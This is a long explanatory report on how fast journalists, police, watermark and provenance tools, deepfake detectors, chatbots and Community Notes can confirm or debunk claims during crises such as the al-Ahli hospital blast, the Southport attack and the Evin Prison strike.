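At 6:59 p.m. on October 17, 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas controls, blamed an Israeli airstrike. Israel later blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, which denied responsibility.

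Lambert (2023), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, followed the BBC's coverage by the minute, and Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) did the same for the Times's home page, using copies saved by the Internet Archive. The table converts their times to Gaza time, two hours ahead of London and seven ahead of New York. (Lambert labels the time of the blast GMT, but it is British Summer Time.)

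| Gaza time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:59 p.m. | Explosion |
| 8:36 p.m. | The Times's live blog reports an Israeli strike, citing the health ministry |
| 8:39 p.m. | The live blog adds that Israel's military is checking |
| 8:51 p.m. | A BBC alert to millions of people reports an Israeli airstrike, with "Palestinian officials say" at the end |
| 9:09 p.m. | The Times's home page leads with "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital" and a similar attribution |
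| By 9:47 p.m. | The military analyst Justin Bronk publicly questions whether it was an airstrike |
| Just after 10 p.m. | The BBC's Jon Donnison says on air that it is "hard to see what else" it could be |
| By 10:42 p.m. | Protests break out in Ramallah and Amman |
| 10:44 p.m. | The Times's home page adds that Israel urges caution |
| 11:01 p.m. | The Times drops "Israeli Strike" from its headline and adds Israel's claim about a rocket |
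| 11:18 p.m. | The BBC's alert account posts Israel's denial |

Other outlets did much the same as the BBC and the Times. Reuters called the blast an Israeli airstrike in its first dispatch, citing officials in Gaza, and AP put the health ministry's account in its headline, according to Connecticut Public's *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast after relying on Hamas* (2023).

The Times's live blog reported early on, at 8:39, that the Israeli military was looking into the claim, but its home page did not mention this until 10:44, more than two hours later. Adding it to the home page sooner would have fixed part of the problem and required no further verification, because the Times had already published the information on the live blog, where fewer readers would see it.

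Two days after the explosion, the BBC accepted that Donnison had been wrong to speculate, but pointed out that he had never reported an Israeli strike as fact (Press Gazette's *BBC News deputy CEO says broadcaster ‘doubling down’ on getting language right* (2023)). The Times took six days to publish an editors' note, in which it admitted that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them.

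#### What the videos could show

Verifying the footage itself was fairly quick. An independent analyst posted a geolocation of the blast that same day, and NPR (2023) had confirmed the location by the next day. AFP's *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023) confirmed that an Al Jazeera broadcast had captured the explosion, but the experts AFP interviewed would not definitively rule out any cause.

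The Al Jazeera video shows that a genuine, correctly located clip can still mislead. In it, a light rises into the night sky and vanishes in a flash, and seconds later something explodes at the hospital. Many viewers thought a Palestinian rocket had failed in midair and fallen on the hospital. BBC Verify synchronized the broadcast with two other videos and found too little evidence to connect the flash with the explosion (Herd, *Synced videos show moment of Al-Ahli hospital blast*). Human Rights Watch (2023) later concluded that the light was probably an Israeli interceptor missile that hit a rocket over Israeli territory, too far away for the debris to have reached the hospital.

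Timestamps also caused trouble. Israel's military posted a video that appeared to show the blast happening at about 8 p.m., some 40 minutes after the first public reports of it, and then deleted the post. The Forward's *The shifting narratives of the Gaza hospital bombing* describes people taking the mismatch as proof that Israel was lying. It proved only that the video was bad evidence, though deleting the post was bound to make the military look suspicious.

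Human Rights Watch published its findings on November 26, 40 days after the explosion. It had analyzed videos, photographs and satellite images, interviewed five witnesses and consulted weapons experts. The crater measured about 90 by 60 centimeters and was at most 40 centimeters deep, far too small for the large bombs that Israel was dropping on Gaza. A video filmed 160 meters from the hospital recorded the sound of a munition with a motor. Human Rights Watch judged a large air-dropped bomb highly unlikely and concluded that the explosion came from an apparent rocket of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, but it could not establish who had fired it.

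With fragments of the munition, investigators might have answered that within days. Human Rights Watch could not visit the site, and a witness said that employees of Gaza's interior ministry had taken all the shrapnel on the evening of the explosion. One Hamas official promised that the remains would soon be "shown to the world", while another said that the missile had dissolved "like salt in the water". The investigators found no public picture of any fragments. The delay was long because they lacked access to physical evidence, and more video analysts would not have fixed that.

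The death toll was uncertain too. The figure on the Times's home page rose from at least 200 dead to at least 500 within 16 minutes. The health ministry later put the toll at 471, which Human Rights Watch could not corroborate. The director of the hospital that received the victims said it was closer to 250.

#### Did haste cause the damage?

Political leaders reacted before any careful analysis could have been done. Mahmoud Abbas, president of the Palestinian Authority, canceled a meeting with Joe Biden shortly after 10 p.m., and King Abdullah of Jordan later called off the summit where he and Abbas were due to see Biden. Lambert blames a rush to report, and the coverage may well have contributed. But the health ministry's accusation was already public, and leaders in Amman and Ramallah probably didn't need BBC alerts to hear it. The summit could easily have been canceled without the early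 headlines.

The newsrooms also had some excuse. Foreign reporters could hardly get into Gaza, and Israel's account was not enough to settle the matter. Connecticut Public points out that the Israeli military at first denied that one of its soldiers shot the Al Jazeera journalist Shireen Abu Akleh in 2022, then acknowledged that one probably had. With hundreds of people reportedly dead, a newsroom that said nothing for 40 days would have been useless.

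The BBC and the Times could have published just as quickly, and avoided a correction, with a headline such as "Explosion at Gaza hospital kills many, cause unknown." Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, took this approach on the day of the blast, calling for an independent investigation without assigning blame.

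## Can officials shorten the lag by speaking sooner?

Some claims are very hard for outsiders to verify. A fact-checker can trace an old video to an archive, but can't look into a police cell or behind the fence of a chemical plant. The people who control the site or the records can often answer in minutes. The fire captain near the Pentagon took about five minutes to conclude that nothing had exploded, and Network Rail's engineers cleared the Lancaster bridge by inspecting it.

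Officials often have good reasons to wait. They may not know the answer yet, or releasing a detail may put someone in danger. Relatives should hear about a death from a police officer before they read about it on X. In England and Wales, contempt of court law also restricts publishing facts about a suspect that could prejudice a jury. The College of Policing's *Media and communications*, national guidance for British police forces, tells officers to verify what they release, avoid compromising legal proceedings and consider the wishes of victims' families.

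Merseyside Police handled two emergencies ten months apart and released information much faster in the second.

### Southport and Liverpool

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls in a knife attack in Southport, a seaside town in northwest England. On May 26, 2025, a man drove a car into a crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade.

The important falsehoods about Southport were written claims, not footage. Soon after the news broke, an account called Europe Invasion wrote that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant", according to The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025). A false name for him also spread quickly. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that AI helped drive some of the false stories, including at a website that published the name, and that the motive was mainly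 money. But *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, records a tweet containing the name about an hour before the website published it.

AI-generated songs calling on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker also circulated, along with caricatures of Muslims (Intersec, 2026). These were propaganda and did not purport to be recordings of the attack. Geolocation and AI detectors could not have identified the suspect.

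The times in the table come from the committee, The Independent's *Police told to reveal ethnicity of suspects under interim guidance* (2025), the BBC's *Why police released details about Liverpool crash suspect so quickly* and The Spectator.

| | Southport, 2024 | Liverpool, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 29, shortly before noon | May 26, just after 6 p.m. |
| First statement on the suspect's background | 6:30 p.m.: originally from Cardiff | 7:53 p.m.: white British man, 53, from the Liverpool area |
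| Next important detail | 7:18 p.m.: born in Cardiff | About 11 p.m.: police rule out terrorism |
| Name | Three days later, once age restrictions no longer applied | Later, with the criminal charges |
| Disorder | Riot near the Southport mosque the next evening, then in other towns | No comparable riots |

A little over 24 hours before the riot, police announced that the Southport suspect was born in Cardiff, which contradicted claims that he had just arrived in Britain. The BBC's statement that false claims about his name and arrival "went unchecked" is therefore too strong. But the announcement didn't mention his religion, and The Independent reports that it did little to stop the false claims.

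Uncertainty had delayed even this detail. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Merseyside's chief constable, Serena Kennedy, said that when she held her first press conference, police knew the suspect had moved from Cardiff but not whether he was born there. She released what she knew and updated it later. This seems a good way to handle incomplete facts, although the phrase "originally from Cardiff" did not rule out the rumor that he was an asylum seeker.

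By the evening of July 31, there had been disorder in Southport and, as Kennedy recalled, three other cities. She wanted to announce the suspect's religion along with the charges, to counter the belief that he was a Muslim. At 4:43 p.m., her force first emailed the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, to suggest a joint press conference. The force sent a draft statement at about 9:30. A local prosecutor then came to police headquarters and spent about 90 minutes discussing it with Kennedy and her colleagues. The prosecutor objected that mentioning religion might interfere with the case.

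Kennedy removed the reference to religion. At 11:30 p.m. the prosecution service's national press team emailed to say she could include it, but she and her colleagues were already downstairs preparing for the press conference and nobody saw the message. Everyone involved knew the fact, so better communication between the two offices could have made it public that night. But the Southport riot had taken place the evening before, so at best the announcement might have helped in towns where trouble came later.

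Liverpool went more smoothly. Clips of the car were online almost at once, according to Newsio, and police described the arrested man within two hours. The BBC says this rapidly reduced disinformation, though Euronews (2025) still found a wave of false claims.

### Did speed make the difference?

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, compared the two cases. The Guardian reported that they credited the quick police statement in Liverpool with helping to prevent unrest, along with the councillors, emergency services and community leaders who backed it up with the same message. Many people distrust the police and the government, so hearing the facts from someone else may have helped. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

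The content of the Liverpool statement may have mattered more than its timing. The suspect was white and British, so people hoping to blame migrants or Muslims could not use the arrest to do so. If police had arrested a recent migrant, saying so within two hours might have inflamed the situation. The Southport suspect was also a child, which limited what the authorities could release, and he had murdered three young girls, whereas nobody died in the Liverpool crash.

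The courts had also imprisoned many rioters between the two events. Sir Andy Cooke, who heads the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, said in its *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that the sentences "undoubtedly had a deterrent effect". If so, some people who might have rioted in Liverpool had a reason to stay at home, regardless of what the police announced.

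In its May 2025 report, the inspectorate called the causes of the 2024 disorder complex and found no conclusive evidence that any particular group had planned it. It concluded that the speed and volume of online content had helped the disorder spread and that police had failed to keep up. It said they should "fill the information void with the truth". Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, said the authorities could and should have released more information about the Southport suspect. When the Home Affairs Committee asked Kennedy whether doing so on the first day might have stopped the disorder from escalating, she said she couldn't answer.

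Comparing dozens of incidents would give better evidence, but police are most likely to release extra details when tension is already high. Early statements could therefore coincide with more disorder even if each statement reduced it.

### What police may now release

Before these cases, police were freer to disclose details about suspects than their statements suggested. No law prevented them from giving a suspect's nationality or ethnicity after a charge, according to Hyphen's *What you need to know about plans to disclose suspects' ethnicity* (2025), but they didn't usually do so. On August 13, 2025, interim guidance encouraged forces to give both when charging someone in a high-profile or sensitive case.

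The College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes* (February 23, 2026) allows earlier disclosure. In high-profile or sensitive cases, police may now consider giving a suspect's nationality and ethnicity on arrest, and should confirm them on charge. They must first weigh the risk to public safety, any false claims raising tension, and media interest. A senior officer decides in consultation with the force's head of communications and prosecutors. Names normally wait until charge. The College of Policing's *Major incidents* (2026) also requires plans for informing the public around the clock.

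These rules would only partly have solved the problem in Southport, where the rumor was that the suspect was a Muslim asylum seeker. The guidance leaves immigration status to the Home Office, the interior ministry, and doesn't list religion among the details police normally release. A senior officer could approve releasing the suspect's religion as additional information, but might have to consult prosecutors first, which took 90 minutes in 2024.

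False names are also hard for police to correct. When someone asks about a name before a suspect is charged, the guidance tells police to answer that they "neither confirm nor deny" it. This is frustrating if the name is wrong, but if police denied every wrong name, their refusal to deny the right one would confirm it.

Faster disclosure in some cases also changes what people infer from silence in others. Suppose police make 100 high-profile arrests, half of them of white British suspects. They quickly reveal the ethnicity of 45 of the white British suspects but only 15 of the others. Of the 40 suspects whose ethnicity they haven't revealed, 35 (87.5%) are not white British. The public would be right to infer from silence that a suspect is likely not white British, but someone would probably apply that inference to the wrong suspect.

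If police disclose a suspect's ethnicity only in some cases, people may draw conclusions from their silence in others. The BBC asked what police would do after arresting a recent migrant or someone with a clearly Muslim name. Madhyamam Online's *UK police facing pressure to reveal ethnicity of suspects* describes politicians who say that withholding information now leads to more speculation. A commentator in The Spectator wants police to give ethnicity and nationality whenever they publicize a charge, with rare exceptions. That would make silence less revealing, but police would also be publishing details that often have nothing to do with the crime. The family of one of the Southport victims called ethnicity "completely irrelevant".

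### When officials take sides

Merseyside Police had no obvious interest in lying about the suspect's birthplace, but a government at war often has an interest in what people believe, so its quick statement may only add another claim to check. After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital, Gaza's health ministry and Israel blamed different sides within hours, and neither account settled the matter.

Officials can also spread synthetic footage. On June 23, 2025, Israel attacked Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted a six-second, black-and-white video of the prison gates exploding. DW reports that The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or referred to the video, then deleted the footage and added disclaimers.

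The video was probably an AI animation of the 2023 photograph, whose leafless shrubs later helped expose the fake. ABC News found that the straight lines of a door wobbled after the blast and that a camera label was in English, although Iran's main language is Farsi. The attack itself was real. Israel's defense minister had announced it, and Iran's judiciary later confirmed it. A newsroom that asked either government whether the prison had been attacked could have got a correct answer and still published a fake video. ThreatBeat contrasts the minister's clip with footage filmed from a nearby apartment.

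Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced the fake to a network of more than 50 inauthentic X accounts. They judged that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with it, most likely ran the network. The AI Incident Database puts the attack between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. in Tehran and the fake video at about 12:05, during the strikes. According to Dawn, the network began posting about explosions at 11:52, before the first media reports, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that an outsider without advance knowledge could have done this.

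The clock times alone are weaker evidence than that suggests. Residents could have heard the explosions by 11:52, and 48 minutes is long enough to animate an old photograph. But the network's activity also seems to have followed parts of Israel's wider military campaign, which makes the attribution more plausible. None of this shows that Sa'ar knew the video was fake. Newsrooms should still have treated the minister like any other uploader and asked who filmed the video and where the original file was.

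### When witnesses can't answer

Governments can also slow verification by silencing people who could contradict a false claim, as Iran did when it cut internet access in January 2026. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that shutdowns block the credible information needed to debunk deceptive campaigns. During the June 2025 war, Meta had partner fact-checkers in Israel but none in Iran, so local knowledge was scarce even before the shutdown.

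An internet shutdown doesn't stop someone in another country from generating a video of Tehran. It may keep people inside Iran from seeing the video, but people elsewhere can still watch it, and fewer Iranians are online to dispute it. It's hard to say how many hours this adds to the verification lag. Investigators can check some claims once a satellite image is available, but others depend on a witness they may not be able to reach for weeks.

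The United Arab Emirates kept internet access on during the Iranian strikes of 2026, but its posting rules led some residents to delete material. Such rules can have a sound military reason, since footage of an impact may help an attacker aim the next missile. But they do not bind people making fakes abroad.

Officials who impose such restrictions could partly make up for the loss by quickly publishing their own pictures of places supposedly in ruins. A date-stamped video of an undamaged tower reveals little that an attacker can't already see. Pictures of real damage are more sensitive, and a government that wants its cities to look safe has another reason to withhold them.

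## How quickly can software show that footage is synthetic?

A journalist with a copy of a clip can check it with software without waiting for police to release details or a witness to reply. They can look for a hidden watermark, read a provenance record (signed data on how a file was made and edited), or run a detector, which estimates from the footage itself whether AI generated it. Each check usually takes seconds or minutes, but finding a usable copy and working out what the result proves can take much longer.

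### Reading a watermark

Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to the pixels of each image or video frame that Google's generators produce, in a pattern people can't see. When a user uploads a file to check, the other network searches for that pattern, which it can recognize even after cropping or compression.

A positive SynthID result is strong evidence that AI from Google or another participating company produced or edited at least part of the picture, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI, which now uses SynthID too, warns that its check can't distinguish an image the AI created from one that a user uploaded and the AI edited. Sharpening a genuine photo of a flood with an AI tool may well leave a watermark on it.

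The fake picture of Nicolás Maduro's arrest was almost ideal for this method. Ian Weber had made it with Google's generator and cropped out only the visible watermark. About six weeks earlier, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) had announced that Google was opening image checks to everyone who used its Gemini chatbot. Checkers didn't need a witness in Caracas or an official photo for comparison.

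The checkers needed a good copy because the most common version looked like a photo of a television screen. Even in a cleaner copy, EBU Spotlight found the watermark only in small areas, and suggested that an added date stamp and grainy effect had weakened it. Watermarks were easier to detect in an Instagram slideshow of other supposed arrest photos, where the checkers tested every picture and found them across large areas with very high confidence.

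The verdict on Weber's picture came about five hours after he posted it, and the check itself probably took very little of that time. Lead Stories seems to have run its detectors on the fake Kerch Bridge video about twenty hours after the strike. A faster tool would have saved almost no time in either case.

#### Why a missing watermark settles nothing

If the tool finds no watermark, a camera may have taken the picture, a generator that doesn't use SynthID may have made it, or someone may have damaged its watermark. Google acknowledges in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that the tool may miss a watermark after many alterations. Wu and colleagues also describe MarkNull, a method published in 2026 for deliberately removing watermarks.

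Ordinary copying often does less damage to a watermark. In July 2026, SynthID exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A clean screen recording of a video is similar to a screenshot, so the watermark has a reasonable chance of surviving. Filming a screen with a phone does more damage because it adds glare, blur and a slanted angle.

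The success in the Maduro case also depended on which generator Weber used. OpenAI adopted SynthID only in May 2026, so if Weber had used ChatGPT that January, the same check would have found nothing.

#### When the chatbot gets in the way

Most people reach SynthID through Gemini, which can misreport the result. In January 2026 the White House posted a photo of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, while an official's version of the same scene showed her composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three checks of the crying version. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. Hours later it called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID, and within another hour it reported that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI. The White House didn't dispute that the image was doctored, but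 nobody outside Google could tell which answer about the watermark was correct.

Lead Stories (2026) found a more systematic fault in Gemini, which appeared to repeat the first file's result for every later file uploaded in the same chat. A journalist who checked a fake video and then a genuine one in the same chat could therefore have called both fake. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had fixed the problem.

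Google also limits Gemini users to about ten image checks and ten video checks in 24 hours, with at most five minutes of video in total. That is enough for one suspicious clip, but not for a team like the one at Reuters that sorts through hundreds of items a day. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* mentions a separate SynthID dashboard that gives early testers more detailed results.

### Reading a provenance record

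C2PA, the main standard for provenance records, uses signatures instead of hidden patterns. When a camera or AI generator that supports C2PA saves a file, it records statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture data, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Software can later check the file by recomputing the hash, testing the signature and confirming that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Viewers see the result as Content Credentials.

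A valid record shows that a trusted signer made those statements about this file and that nobody has altered the signed data since. OpenAI's signature is close to conclusive evidence that the file came from its tools. A camera's signature is good evidence that a camera took the picture, but not that the scene was real. Anyone could point a C2PA camera at a television showing Weber's fake and get a valid record. Recycled footage can also carry a valid record, although the record's date may expose a false caption.

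A missing record does not show whether footage is synthetic, because records are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways a record can be lost. Compression changes the picture data so that it no longer matches the hash, and a screen recording is a new file without the original's record. Editing software that supports the standard can add its changes to the record and sign them, but other software may drop the record.

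OpenAI combines watermarks with provenance records because a watermark is harder to lose and a provenance record contains more information. Its public checking tool looks for both and gives no conclusion when it finds neither.

Provenance records may be more useful for confirming real footage than for exposing fakes. People who make fakes will use tools that leave no record, or strip the record out, but a witness has good reason to keep it. A worker at a burning chemical plant could send a newsroom the original video with a signed record of the time and device, which would save the desk much of the work of dating it. OpenAI notes that camera manufacturers and news organizations already use the provenance standard. But the worker's phone has to create the record, and the worker has to reply to the newsroom.

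### Which generators and platforms carry these signals?

As of late 2026, Google and OpenAI mark the images and audio their models generate, but coverage elsewhere is patchy. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation, Wu and colleagues' review and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

| Generator | Watermark or provenance record |
|---|---|
| Google's image, video and audio tools | SynthID |
| OpenAI's image tools | SynthID and C2PA |
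| OpenAI's audio tools | SynthID |
| OpenAI's video generator, Sora | Discontinued; OpenAI added C2PA records and visible watermarks |
| Open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 | No guarantee, because users can run and modify them on their own computers |

Wu and colleagues mention no watermark or C2PA record in their entries for xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0. These generators may still use them, but a journalist can't assume that a SynthID check covers their output, because it reads only the marks of participating companies. ADM+S, an Australian research center, points out that no unified detection system exists. A journalist who suspects AI may therefore have to try one company's tool after another.

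Platforms often remove provenance records when they process uploads, though some use them first. Meta's disclosures on advertisements rely on what advertisers report or on industry provenance data, according to Wu and colleagues. In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling videos it detects as synthetic when uploaders haven't disclosed that they are. But a platform's label doesn't follow the video to other platforms. The clip of giant waves at Gordon's Bay had an AI label on TikTok but appeared on Threads as real.

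### Running a detector

A detector needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator. Typically, it splits a video into frames and measures features such as fine noise, movement between frames, or how plausibly objects behave. It combines the measurements into a score and labels the clip fake if the score passes a threshold. Its developers have usually trained it on clips they know to be real or fake.

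A positive result means that the clip resembles known fakes more than known real footage. A fake from a new generator may not, so it can get a negative result. The 99.8% score that Lead Stories got for the Kerch Bridge video does not mean there is a 99.8% chance that AI made the clip.

Few studies have tested detectors on fakes that actually circulated, and their material is getting old. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC on these. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item, so 50% is guessing, and the loss left the detectors close to useless. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes shared since 2018.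 Paid tools did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, and simple manipulations could defeat them, especially for video.

Newer tests use current generators, but the researchers made the fakes themselves and simulated the effects of reposting. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, many showing crime, disasters or war. With each detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of real videos, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes, and all but two of the 18 caught 4% or less.

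WaveRep looks for faint traces in a picture's fine detail, which compression removes. Its AUC was 93% on the uncompressed videos but fell to almost 50% after five rounds of simulated reposting. Another detector, D3, measures how the picture changes between frames. Its AUC was only about 69%, but it stayed there however many times the researchers compressed the videos.

About 60% of the videos went through at least five rounds of compression, which seems a harsh test for a clip in its first hour. A journalist who finds the original upload may get a much better result than these figures suggest. Searching for the earliest copy can therefore help with new synthetic clips as well as recycled ones.

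Real footage from an emergency is also difficult for detectors. D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher for real videos with ordinary camera faults, such as grain in low light or a lens going in and out of focus, than for other real videos. Phone videos of an explosion at night are likely to have these faults.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven conventional detectors on synthetic crisis footage. They made the footage by giving the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips to nine video generators, much as someone might animate a news photo. The detectors' average AUC ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

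The researchers also tested AI models that others had trained specifically to detect generated video. These caught an average of 46% of the fakes when given the original files and 30% after one simulated round of compression. When the researchers also halved the resolution, cut the video to eight frames per second and added a fake news badge, the models caught 1.4%. Eight frames per second is unusually choppy, so 1.4% is probably too low for ordinary reposts. But adding only the badge to the compressed videos cut the share caught from 30% to 14%, even though the scene was the same.

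Fakes based on real pictures were harder for these models as well. Of one generator's videos, they caught 71% of those made from text alone, 43% of those that started from a real frame, and 28% of those that had a real first and last frame. People have animated real photos to make fake news footage, as somebody probably did for the strike on Evin Prison.

Neither team tested the main commercial detectors that newsrooms can buy, which may do better. But *DF26* (2026) found that most of the detectors it tested performed well on an older set of deepfakes and worse on clips from seven recent generators.

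Detectors are more useful for sound, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). That could help verify a video such as Netanyahu's address in Farsi.

### How often is an alarm right?

Even a good detector can flag about as many real clips as fakes when few of the clips it checks are fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, which is far better than anything Liu and colleagues tested. If a newsroom runs it on 1,000 clips and 200 are fake, it flags 180 fakes and 40 real clips, so about 82% of the flagged clips are fake. If only 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and about 48 real clips, so only 49% of the flagged clips are fake.

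In general, if p is the share of clips that are fake, s the share of fakes caught and f the share of real clips wrongly flagged, the share of correct alarms is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this to the invented detector and to two that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Correct alarms if 20% are fake | Correct alarms if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
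| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 82% | 49% |
| D3, default threshold | 74% | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| WaveRep, strict threshold | 14% | 1% | 78% | 43% |

A negative result can also mislead. If 5% of clips are fake, more than 99% of those that the hypothetical detector clears are real, but 95% of all the clips were real to begin with. A negative result therefore raises the probability that a clip is real by less than five percentage points.

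A newsroom can improve these odds by running the detector only on clips it already has reason to doubt, such as dramatic footage from an unknown account, since more of those will be fake. Using two detectors also helps, but only if they make different mistakes. If two detectors as accurate as the invented one erred independently, 94% of the clips that both flagged would be fake, even if only 5% of all clips were. In practice, both may misclassify the same dark, grainy video.

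False alarms are especially harmful during a war. In spring 2026 NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photos related to the Iran war through five commercial detectors, which wrongly labeled them AI-generated in 13% of the tests. ScamAI alone made six of the ten errors, so the choice of tool matters a great deal, though 15 photos are too few to rank the tools reliably.

Anyone who wants to dismiss a real photo can publish such an error as proof, or invent one. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) includes an image that purports to be a heatmap analysis of a photo taken in Iran. Heatmaps use color to mark supposedly suspicious areas, and few viewers could tell a real one from a fake.

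Specialists aren't enthusiastic about detectors either. For *The Verification Crisis* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked 21 experts to rate five remedies for AI disinformation. Detection software came last, at about 3.4 out of 7, and the experts preferred provenance standards and regulation. These are the opinions of a small, mostly European group, but tests of detectors also give reason for doubt.

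#### Asking a forensic expert

When detectors disagree, a newsroom can ask a forensic expert to examine the file. GIJN recommends specialists such as Hany Farid for high-stakes stories. It also describes checks that take longer than running a detector, such as testing whether lines drawn between objects and their reflections meet at one point. An expert can judge whether a high detector score comes from AI generation or from compression.

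GIJN gives no turnaround times, and nobody seems to have measured them systematically. The work requires an available expert and a good copy of the footage. An answer the next day could still keep a newsroom from broadcasting a fake or discrediting genuine evidence, but if the clip's half-life is two hours, or even six, most of its first-day audience would already have seen it.

### Chatbots as instant checkers

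Many people skip these tools and ask a chatbot whether a video is real. On X they can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply almost immediately.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote about the conflict between June 12 and 15, 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab looked closely at several cases but didn't grade every post. One case was an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies.

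Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport in Tel Aviv. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some replies cited the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. The 31% covers only this video and is not Grok's general error rate. Grok was more cautious about a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently replying, more than 170 times, that it couldn't verify the claim.

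Grok's replies improved once the volunteers had checked the video. It began citing their note at 2:40 p.m., a minute after the earliest screenshot that shows the note, and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. A few replies still called the video real. This suggests that a chatbot can be quite good at passing on a published verdict but unreliable before one exists, when people most need an answer.

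A chatbot can reach the wrong conclusion even from accurate news reports. When asked about an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, Grok cited coverage of Iranian strikes by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and judged the video authentic. The strikes had happened, but the articles did not establish whether this video showed them.

In 2026 Grok made the opposite mistake when it kept describing the real photograph of the school in Minab as old for hours. According to RTVE's account, quoted by EBU Spotlight, Grok also called the news reports a hoax and treated unsupported messages from disinformation accounts as true. So a chatbot that uses social media for context can repeat the rumor a user wants to check. RTVE could check the fake schoolbag picture much more easily because SynthID showed that Google's AI had made it.

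Chatbots are not much better at judging the video itself. Liang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose AI models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 63% (the average of its accuracy on real and on generated clips). On 633 fakes that had fooled all five human reviewers, paired with the real clips they were based on, it scored 55%, barely above guessing. Newer models may do better, but PolitiFact quotes the analyst Tal Hagin warning that a chatbot's accuracy also depends on how recent its information is and how a user phrases the question. Even a better model has no reliable recent information to draw on if nobody has published any yet.

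### An AI label on a false emergency

The fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing had an AI label from the start, so no detector could have identified it as synthetic sooner. The authorities detained the publisher despite the label, reportedly for six days.

Some viewers won't notice a label like this, and others may conclude from it that someone has used AI to illustrate a real collapse, as happened with the attack on the Kerch Bridge. A driver who believes the collapse was real might avoid the bridge, and relatives might call emergency services. Wu and colleagues don't report how many people saw the Chongqing video or acted on it, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

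As in Lancaster, people needed to know whether the bridge was still standing, and someone had to look at the bridge or a live camera to tell them.

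## How quickly do crowd-written notes appear on false posts?

Even after a newsroom has exposed a fake video, people watching it on X may not find out unless a Community Note appears under the post. The volunteers who write and rate these notes must have used X for at least six months and have a verified phone number. They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched those notes' eventual outcomes, as Mohammadi and colleagues explain.

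### From draft to display

At first, only other volunteers can see a new note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone once its scoring system finds it helpful. In practice this takes at least ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team. Volunteers can keep rating a note after it appears, so it can later disappear. Its status becomes final after two weeks.

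In the pilot version, X simply displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Volunteers tended to approve notes from their own political side, so X switched to a "bridging" algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give its equation for the rating that person u should give note n:

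expected rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

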